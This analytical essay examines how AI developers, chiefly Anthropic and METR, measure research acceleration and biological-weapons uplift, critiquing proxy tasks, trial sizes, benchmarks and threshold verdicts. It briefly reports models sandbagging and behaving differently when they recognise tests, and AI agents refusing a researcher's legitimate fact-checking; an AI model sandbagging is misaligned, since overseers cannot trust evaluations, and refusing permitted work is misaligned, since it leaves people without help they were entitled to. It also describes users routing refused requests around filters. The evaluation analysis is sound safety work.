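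In METR's follow-up, which it described in February 2026, AI appeared to speed developers up. Those who returned from the original study took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most.

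The control group is disappearing in software studies too, here because people refuse to join it. METR decided to redesign its experiment. One alternative is to compare what teams produce over time, but better models, new staff and more computing power all affect output at once.

### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with the model they are rating.

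If the company's staff would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and it now took none of their time, they would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. To reach a doubling, they would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast. On the other hand, some of the work that Claude leads may be work nobody would have bothered to do without it, which adds less to progress. The pace could therefore be above or below the threshold, though how fast the share is rising is more worrying than its current level.

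Anthropic has so far concluded that no model has crossed the threshold. In July, it found that Opus 5 had neither caused a doubling nor come close to replacing its researchers, the same grounds it had given for Mythos 5. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers in ability. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

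METR has questioned the evidence for such verdicts more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered a survey of how employees used the models to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and accurate answers are hard to get, as METR knew from its own work. It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

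Anthropic's next risk report, in August, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is far too close to two for any of these methods to detect the difference.

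METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes serious.

The most thorough outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its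 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its competitors. A doubling on an index also means a doubling of progress only if every point represents the same amount of improvement, and nobody can verify that.

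Anthropic's threshold applies only to acceleration caused by AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With a total of 1.9, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the pace due to AI is about 1.7 times the earlier one. At the same share, the total would have to be 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2, and 2.25 is well inside METR's confidence interval. Anthropic's verdict is therefore defensible as a best guess, but the evidence is far too weak to rule out that the company has crossed its own threshold.

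Part of this uncertainty is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster research would cause the acceleration that the threshold is about. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible readings.

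The test of replacement looks clearer for now. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the relevant abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure, which makes such judgements more difficult.

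A doubling of pace also has the disadvantage of becoming visible late. The index rises only when the company has finished and tested a new model, and analysts need several models to tell a lasting change in the trend from one unusually good release. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. If it does keep increasing, Anthropic could be well past a factor of two by the time the index shows that the doubling was sustained.

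## Whether a threshold can be validated

When a company sets a capability threshold, it predicts that models below it are safe enough to release without stronger safeguards. The obvious way to check this would be to let people attempt the harm with models on both sides of the threshold and count the successes. Nobody may run that test for a biological attack, so direct evidence could come only from a real one.

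A year without an attack is weak evidence that a threshold is right. The threshold may instead be too high, with an attack avoided only by luck, or it may be needlessly low. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, and if they work, they also remove the evidence of whether they were needed. An attack aided by a model below the threshold would be strong evidence that the threshold is too high, but even that could be bad luck, since every threshold accepts some risk.

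Researchers therefore have to use substitutes for the missing test. They can measure uplift on safe tasks, estimate statistically how large it could be, predict it from models' test scores, or consult expert forecasts and records of misuse.

### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

A *proxy task* is a safe task that researchers use in place of a dangerous one. For example, participants in Active Site's trial produced a harmless virus. Researchers can use such a result to judge danger only if AI helps about as much with the dangerous task. There is a decent case that it does, because growing cells and assembling DNA take the same skills whatever the purpose. Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success in the trial would correlate strongly with the ability to build a disease-causing virus from start to finish over several months.

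The amount of help a model gives could still differ between the safe task and the dangerous one. Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from their models, which might leave a model excellent at the safe task and poor at the dangerous one. An attacker also has to work in secret and may have no way to check an intermediate result, whereas trial participants could submit samples for assessment. But an attacker may be far more persistent than someone paid by the hour.

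Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether a proxy is valid. Experts rate each task on 18 features, which cover the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires and the risks it poses. One formula turns the ratings of the proxy and the dangerous task into a similarity score, and another turns that score into the probability that the proxy is valid. "Valid" means that uplift on the proxy and uplift on the dangerous task have a correlation of at least 0.25, where 0 is no linear relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

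In their worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials that someone could misuse. The similarity is 0.78, and the predicted probability of validity is 0.88. This second figure is only an illustration, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the two coefficients in the formula:

probability of validity = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 × similarity))

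With these coefficients, almost any proxy would look acceptable, because a pair of tasks with a similarity of 0 would still have a 68% chance of validity, and a pair with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance.

A correlation of 0.25 is also a weak requirement, because it means that uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task. If both follow a bell curve, a model with above-average uplift on the proxy has a 58% chance of above-average uplift on the dangerous task, compared with 50% by chance. Elsewhere in the same paper, the suggested minimum is an R² of 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and raises the 58% to 67%. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough to set a threshold. If uplift on the dangerous task were always ten times the uplift on the proxy, the correlation would be 1, but a limit taken directly from the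 proxy would be too lenient by a factor of ten.

The similarity formula has a separate problem. Let a and b be the two tasks' ratings on each feature and w the weight of that feature. The printed formula is:

similarity = Σwab / (Σwa × Σwb)

This measure should give 1 for two identical tasks, but it doesn't always. With equal weights that add up to one, the proxy in the worked example has a similarity of 1.22 with itself. If every weight is 1, the similarity is 0.07. Vaccaro and colleagues don't print the weights they used, so readers can't reproduce the 0.78. The usual measure, cosine similarity, always gives 1 for identical tasks, and with equal weights it gives 0.90 for the pair in the worked example. Because all the ratings are positive, though, even two tasks with random ratings between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75.

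These faults are easy to repair, and Vaccaro and colleagues present the method as an example for others to refine. The lack of data is much harder to fix. To estimate real coefficients, researchers would need to know the uplift on both the proxy and the dangerous task for many pairs. Testing a pair with one model gives a single data point, which is not enough to calculate a correlation, so each pair needs trials with several models. Twenty pairs and five models would require 100 measurements of uplift on dangerous tasks, the measurements that proxies are supposed to make unnecessary.

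Researchers could instead calibrate the method on safe tasks alone, by checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on another. This is worth doing, because a proxy that fails to predict uplift on similar safe tasks is unlikely to predict it on a dangerous one. But success would not test the step from safe tasks to dangerous ones. In the worked example, the two tasks have almost the same profile on the 14 features for thinking, knowledge and resources (a cosine similarity of 0.99) and differ mainly on the four for risk (0.65). A safe proxy has to differ from the dangerous task in risk, and comparing safe tasks cannot show how much that difference affects uplift.

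There are often several such steps. A company may use test questions as a proxy for a written plan, the plan as a proxy for laboratory work, and the laboratory work as a proxy for an attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 tests, finds that validity declines along chains like this and notes that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. If each of three links has a correlation of 0.8, and the first and last measures are related only through those links, the correlation between them is 0.51. If each link has a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.125, which is below even the lenient minimum.

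Turner (2026) reviews hundreds of papers in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The main theme is the gap between what biosecurity tests of AI measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Another review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), notes that researchers have often not established whether accuracy on written or computer-based tasks predicts performance in a laboratory.

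Understanding why AI helps may be a better guide than a similarity score to whether the help will carry over to dangerous tasks. If AI supplies information that people lack, the help should carry over to dangerous tasks where missing information is the obstacle, provided the model has the information those tasks require. Help that comes from keeping people motivated may not carry over to attackers, who are motivated already. The rich descriptions that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends seem most valuable for learning why AI helps.

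### How many people a claim of safety takes

Even with a perfect proxy, a trial can raise a false alarm about a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. False alarms can lead to safeguards that block legitimate work. When Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check his review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so he did the work by hand. But false alarms are easier to correct than missed dangers, because a company can remove unnecessary safeguards after a second test, while nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

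An invented example shows how much this asymmetry matters. Suppose people succeed 6.6% of the time without AI, as in Active Site's trial, and there is a 10% chance that a new model doubles that rate and a 90% chance that it does nothing. Suppose also that missing the doubling does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. A trial with 76 people per group and the usual 5% significance level (one-sided, since only an increase matters) would miss a real doubling 61% of the time. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 6.1 units. If researchers raised the alarm whenever the AI group did better at all, false alarms would be ten times as common, but the expected harm would fall to 1.3 units.

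Vaccaro and colleagues recommend keeping the 5% level and recruiting enough people for 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. If p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The first 1.645 comes from the significance level and the second from the power. With a baseline of 6.6%, the formula gives these numbers:

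| Rise in success rate | Success rate with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 33% | 44 |
| 3-fold | 20% | 137 |
| 2-fold | 13% | 440 |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 1,500 |

Active Site's trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold rise, but it would have needed almost six times as many people to detect a doubling reliably. The approximation is rough for the smallest group, where only about three people would succeed without AI.

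The number of people a trial needs depends as much on the baseline success rate as on the effect of AI, and researchers have to guess the baseline in advance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial planned around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would require about 75 people per group for 90% power. The actual baseline was about a third of that guess. If it had been 1%, detecting even a fivefold rise would have taken about 390 people per group, and at 0.1% about 4,000. Nearly everyone would presumably fail at a real attack, so the more closely a trial resembles one, the harder it is to detect an effect with the same number of people.

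*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005. At that level, a one-sided test with 440 people per group would miss a doubling 24% of the time instead of 5%.

A trial may find no significant difference only because it had too few participants, so this result does not show that the model is safe. To support a claim of safety, researchers need an *equivalence test*, in which they decide in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for harmful and one for helpful differences, but only the upper limit matters for danger. At the 5% level, a model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies below that limit.

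Based on the published figures, the upper end of the 90% interval for U is about 2.2 for the core tasks in Active Site's trial. The models would pass with the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used in its planning trial, but fail with a limit of 2. The earlier example of one attempt every 20 years allowed a gain of only two percentage points. A trial would need about 3,300 people per group to show that the gain is below that, even if the model made no difference.

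Equivalence tests protect against small samples but not against badly run trials. If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift shrinks and the model looks safer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that these participants may use chatbots after hours, pick up tips from people in the other group, or come across AI-written text online. Researchers usually have a reason to prevent such faults, which make it harder to claim a discovery, but in a safety trial the same faults help the company pass. The standard also recommends that developers state what a trial lacks the statistical power to show, which would at least keep readers from being wrongly reassured by a small trial.

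### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Large trials are also slow. Active Site's ran from late June to late August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Participants received access to two newer models during the trial, the second only four days before it ended. Suppose a trial finds a U of 1.7, and two generations of models appear before the results do, each multiplying people's success rate by 1.3. The newest model's U would then be about 2.9, above the limit of 2.8, even though the tested model was well below it.

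To avoid repeating the trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from *benchmarks*, standard tests that a model takes by itself. The prediction is a weighted sum of scores:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in U when that score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials, then apply them to a new model's scores. For biology, the benchmarks might include a graduate-level exam and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. Researchers would still run human trials as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a limit.

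As written, the equation gives a U of zero to a model that scores zero on everything, which would mean that nobody using it could do anything. A useless model should have a U of about 1, so the equation needs a constant term. Finding data to fit the equation is much harder than adding the constant. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, but only five report uplift ratios, and those five contain nine ratios across four kinds of task. The longest comparable series is for a virus-reconstruction task in Anthropic's tests, with a U of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. With two benchmarks and a constant, the equation would fit any three such numbers perfectly, so the fit would be no evidence that it could predict a fourth.

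The ratios also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a U of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, but a later trial of the same kind found 1.5 for the same model. A model's benchmark scores don't change between trials, so no equation of this kind could have predicted both results. None of the nine ratios is above 2.5, so a prediction of 5 would be far outside the range of the data.

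The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once many models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes well between them. Ellison and colleagues analysed biology benchmarks with item response theory, which estimates how well each question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and found that many tasks are no longer informative. A regression should therefore use the hard questions that still separate models. But the older models in past trials presumably got most of these questions wrong, so those trials provide little information about how scores on them relate to uplift.

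Ho and Berg consider low scores on biology benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, and high scores highly ambiguous. The laboratory trial supports their view of high scores, since models that did very well on written biology made little measurable difference at the bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also warns that models can solve some tasks about genetic sequences without knowing any biology, by using simple statistical features such as the length of the sequence. Benchmarks are therefore an easy way to clear weak models, but the models that people worry about have not been weak for some time.

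Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but they would gain from low ones if high scores triggered costly safeguards. Models can also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that they increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Both effects would make the predicted uplift too low.

Expert estimates can substitute for the missing trials. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and colleagues would like a formula that turns a model's abilities directly into risk, but none exists, so they ask experts to estimate the uplift at several benchmark levels. They also run a simulated version in which LLMs play the experts. The paper gives a preliminary demonstration for a single cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench. Expert elicitation is a reasonable way to get a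 first estimate, but it doesn't solve the validation problem, because checking the experts' estimates would take the same trials that the regression lacks.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Experts can also directly estimate how likely a catastrophe would be at a given level of AI ability, and a threshold depends on that link. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test and had several other abilities. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the estimated risk only about doubled with a fivefold uplift in a real laboratory. These results don't contradict each other, because the surveys had different respondents and the first covered abilities beyond the test. But a company would set a different threshold depending on which survey it used.

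Such forecasts don't isolate the effect of the ability itself. Someone who imagines models matching top virologists probably also imagines that the models have improved at much else and that more people use them, so their higher risk estimate reflects all of these changes.

Nobody will be able to check the forecasts in time to use them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the first survey asked about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. If 2028 passes without one, as it probably will, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will look about equally good. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. One epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but only after investigators agreed that people caused it.

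Researchers can check forecasters on questions that have answers sooner, such as the result of a trial. Parry and colleagues compared the 15 people who had best predicted Active Site's results with the whole group. The 15 gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, only modestly different from the whole group's 0.3%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

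That change was in the sensible direction, but at 0.1 percentage points it was as large as the entire increase in risk that the tolerance in the earlier example allowed. One trial with nine successes would have moved a threshold derived from these forecasts a long way.

### Misuse that companies have caught

Companies can also look at what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

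In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Users asked for help with a grant application for research that a military research institute would carry out on making a virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked these requests. The platform's developers built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model, and after Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days.

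In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a dangerous animal virus. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the models' help to be mainly clerical. In the third, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. The other two cases concerned toxins. The filters let most of that work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

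Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), thinks nobody can determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The researchers' efforts to get around Anthropic's controls could indicate secrecy, or just that ordinary scientists wanted the best tools. Anthropic considers the cases evidence of significant dual-use research by people who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

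To calibrate a threshold, a company needs to know how many people attempt the harm and how much the model raises their chance of success. The records contain neither number. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Five cases imply 25 worrying projects if the company notices one in five, but 250 if it notices one in 50. In the risk model, the acceptable gain in an attacker's chance of success is the tolerated risk divided by the number of attempts, so a tenfold uncertainty about attempts makes the threshold equally uncertain.

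Changes in the number of recorded cases over time are also hard to interpret, because the number rises when a company searches harder and falls when users move to a competitor's model or to one they can run themselves. Some harm might also go unrecognised. Anthropic notes that the virus in the first case circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak.

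Nobody knows what these researchers would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic judged the help to be clerical from its own reading of the conversations, with no control group. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. That is good news about its safeguards, but a capability threshold concerns what people could do with those models if the safeguards were off, and we can't tell that from these cases.

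Cyberattacks are frequent enough for records like these to correct a risk model over time. In biology, such records are mainly useful for correcting the threat model. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold concern people with a basic technical background, but the people in these five cases were working scientists, often with institutional or state support. The cases show that some trained biologists will go to considerable trouble to use these models for dual-use research, though five selected cases cannot show how common such users are. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with scientists like these.

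## How decisions are made when the evidence falls between thresholds

Nobody can show that a capability threshold is in the right place, but a company with a finished model still has to decide how to protect that model. Test results often don't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Anthropic has restricted several models without finding that they had crossed the relevant threshold, and in 2026 it changed its policy to put less weight on thresholds.

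### Ruling a danger out or in

A rule-out test checks for an ability that a dangerous model would need. A model that lacks the ability is below the threshold, but one that has it may still be harmless. A rule-in test checks for something that only a dangerous model could do, so passing it shows that the model is dangerous, but failing it doesn't show that the model is safe. In 2025, most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically need human participants.

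One automated test gave the model two separate tasks in which it had to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus, using software tools but no human help. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between needed more evaluation.

| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |

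The marks are easier for a model to reach than they look, because each model had five attempts. The first task is scored on the best of the five, and the second counts a success in any of them. If all parts of the second task were equally hard, a score of 72% would mean that single attempts succeeded about 22% of the time, and the marks of 50% and 80% would correspond to 13% and 28%. Counting the best attempt makes sense for a determined attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

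Opus 4 passed the upper mark on the first task and scored in the middle zone on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both. Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the stronger safeguards. It relied on other evidence to separate them. For example, Sonnet 4 gave less uplift in the planning trial, and red-teamers (experts who try to get dangerous help from a model) found it similar to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That is a defensible way to use a middle zone, but it means the two marks had very little effect on the decision.

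Another test could no longer rule anything out, because all of Anthropic's recent models exceeded its limit. The test was a set of virology questions with images, and the limit was the average expert score of 22.1%. The models that exceeded it included Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released with the weaker safeguards.

### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with a basic technical background make biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model had crossed this threshold. It did rule out that the model had crossed the next one, which concerned help to state weapons programmes.

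The decision makes sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one. If it is 100 times as bad, as in the earlier example, stronger safeguards are worth having once there is about a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold. A company can therefore reasonably strengthen safeguards even when it thinks the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the decision about Sonnet 4. A model in the middle zone on both virus tasks may well have had more than a 1% chance of being over the threshold. But if companies applied this rule to every model, they would restrict nearly all of them, because the available tests can rarely bring the probability below 1%. Precaution needs some limit, and the right limit depends on how burdensome the safeguards are.

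### From a line to a risk report

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied its thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, so the main question about a new model was which level it required. Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic still has to state whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more weight on the overall risk. It publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together and consider their abilities, the likely attackers and the safeguards. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed it.

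In explaining the change, Anthropic accepted that tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that companies may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity".

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 77% on the first virus task, below the 80% threshold that the older Claude Mythos Preview had passed with 81%. The newer model scored lower because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic did not treat this as a real loss of ability, which seems right. A company that applied the threshold mechanically would have moved its most capable model back into the zone between the thresholds.

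A yes-or-no verdict can also hide a rising risk. Anthropic placed both of these models below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. But it judged that Mythos 5 posed a higher risk of novel weapons than any earlier model, though still a low one.

The objection to relying on judgement is that a company can more easily reach the conclusion it wants once it has seen the results. Koessler and colleagues made this argument for setting risk thresholds in advance. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 illustrates the worry because the company removed the words "significantly help" two weeks before it published its verdict on Mythos 5. In that report, it concluded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which, read literally, is very close to the wording it had removed.

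Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the definition, so it did not invent the change to clear Mythos 5. The old definition also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, a condition missing from the sentence about uplift. Still, outsiders cannot tell how much the upcoming model influenced the new wording.

Anthropic also moved a less important cutoff, in a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. In June, a model counted as "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one disease-causing organism. In the September report on Claude Mythos 5.1, it had to do so for all ten organisms. The change probably didn't affect any verdict, because Anthropic doubts that the test predicts much and plans to drop it. But a cutoff that a company can move this far between two reports doesn't constrain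 the company much.

A company can also use its judgement to be more cautious, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But the company decides each time whether to do so, and its reasons are getting harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions increasingly rely on subjective judgements because its models have outgrown many of the tests with clear scores.

### The CB-2 verdicts of 2026

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Under Anthropic's rule for interpreting the ratings, a median of at least 2 would be a meaningful sign of ability at the level of CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. CB-2 would become plausible if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The median was 2, two biologists gave the model a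 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

The rule is specific, but it could miss a model that replaces specialists in only a few fields. Such a model matters because a weapons team only needs it to replace the specialist the team lacks. Suppose a model matches world-leading experts in one speciality out of five, and 12 experts each test it in a speciality chosen at random. To satisfy the rule, at least four would have to give it a 4, and the chance of that is only about one in five.

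Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on the model's weaknesses. Experts found it excellent at summarising research but poor at judging which ideas would work, and it tended to suggest complicated designs when simpler ones would do. The attack-planning trial with biologists also supported the verdict. The strongest evidence against it came from an unpublished test in which the model designed RNA sequences and predicted their properties. Mythos Preview scored above three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, though it did not beat the best of them.

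In June, Anthropic called the verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear" and placed the model near the threshold. The main evidence for CB-2 was the crop-protection exercise. In another test, models had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly, and some received training data that could mislead them. Most earlier models did worse with that data, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several experts also reported that the model did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

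Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to the good test results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both the science and the models.

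The second reason is weak for this threshold, because the kind of team that CB-2 describes could presumably hire someone who is good with language models. The first reason is stronger, because the models of 2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory despite scoring high on written tests. But nobody has measured this gap for expert teams using current models.

Anthropic also thought that replacing a world-class expert "may now be possible in a few areas", a situation the expert-rating rule is poorly suited to detecting. The company was more cautious than its rule, because it considered the model a borderline case and restricted access to the model's biological abilities.

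Mythos 5.1 received the same verdict in September, with "some uncertainty". The biologists' median rating was again 2, and those who had tried both models rated 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. Two of the three chemists gave 5.1 a 3, and the third gave it a 0. No expert had yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Red-teamers found two further weaknesses: the model sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

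The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final model. It found similar weaknesses in the final model, so it kept the verdict but lowered its confidence a little. A mismatch between versions matters a lot in a rule-out test, because a flaw in the test version makes the final model look safer than it is.

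In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. It has therefore reached the same decision for all four models, although its description of the risk changed considerably between the first model and the second.

### What the critics found

An independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but raised concerns about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic's verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. The three chemists' ratings show why this is a problem. If the one who gave a 0 had not taken part, the panel would have looked unanimous.

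The reviewers also suspected that the automated RNA test had underestimated the model. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and a text allowance that would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. Models often do better on hard problems when they have more resources, so Anthropic could check this objection by raising the model's limits and reporting how its score changes.

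Their most serious complaint was about independence. Anthropic let outside evaluators examine Mythos 5.1 for risks from autonomous AI, but it disclosed no comparable outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks before release. Outside experts took part in the tests, but that is different from reviewing the unpublished results and deciding whether they support the verdict. When a verdict depends on judgement, a second opinion is more useful than another test of the same kind, and it would be much cheaper than a large human trial.

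In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. There are good grounds for this doubt, because the verdicts on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all depended on the models' poor strategic judgement and lack of new ideas. If one training run fixed both problems, the next model could be clearly above the threshold even though its predecessors were clearly below it, and their ratings might have given little warning.

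Testing also comes late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company published its assessment. Filters on a public product can't protect a model from theft during such a period. For Mythos 5, Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model, but it did not think states were prioritising this.

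### Warning levels between the thresholds

A June 2026 proposal starts from the observation that a company needs evidence about nearly the whole path from designing a weapon to releasing it before concluding that a model has crossed CB-2, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain. Even an honest company will therefore lean towards "not crossed".

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a weapon takes five steps, a model helps enough with every step to cross the threshold, and each test has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that its help falls short. If one such result is enough for a verdict of "not crossed", the company will reach that verdict 67% of the time. If the company had instead promised to act once tests showed sufficient help with three of the five steps, it would act 94% of the time.

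The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern one bottleneck and use data that companies can collect, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much people have to correct its work. The company would commit in advance to the safeguards that each level triggers. Partial evidence would count in favour of stronger protection, and a company would have to justify doing nothing.

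For example, a company could promise to restrict advanced biology once expert graders can no longer tell generalists' plans from specialists'. Mythos 5.1 would have met that condition in the September exercise, although a result from five teams is too little to rely on alone. Google's alert thresholds serve a related purpose.

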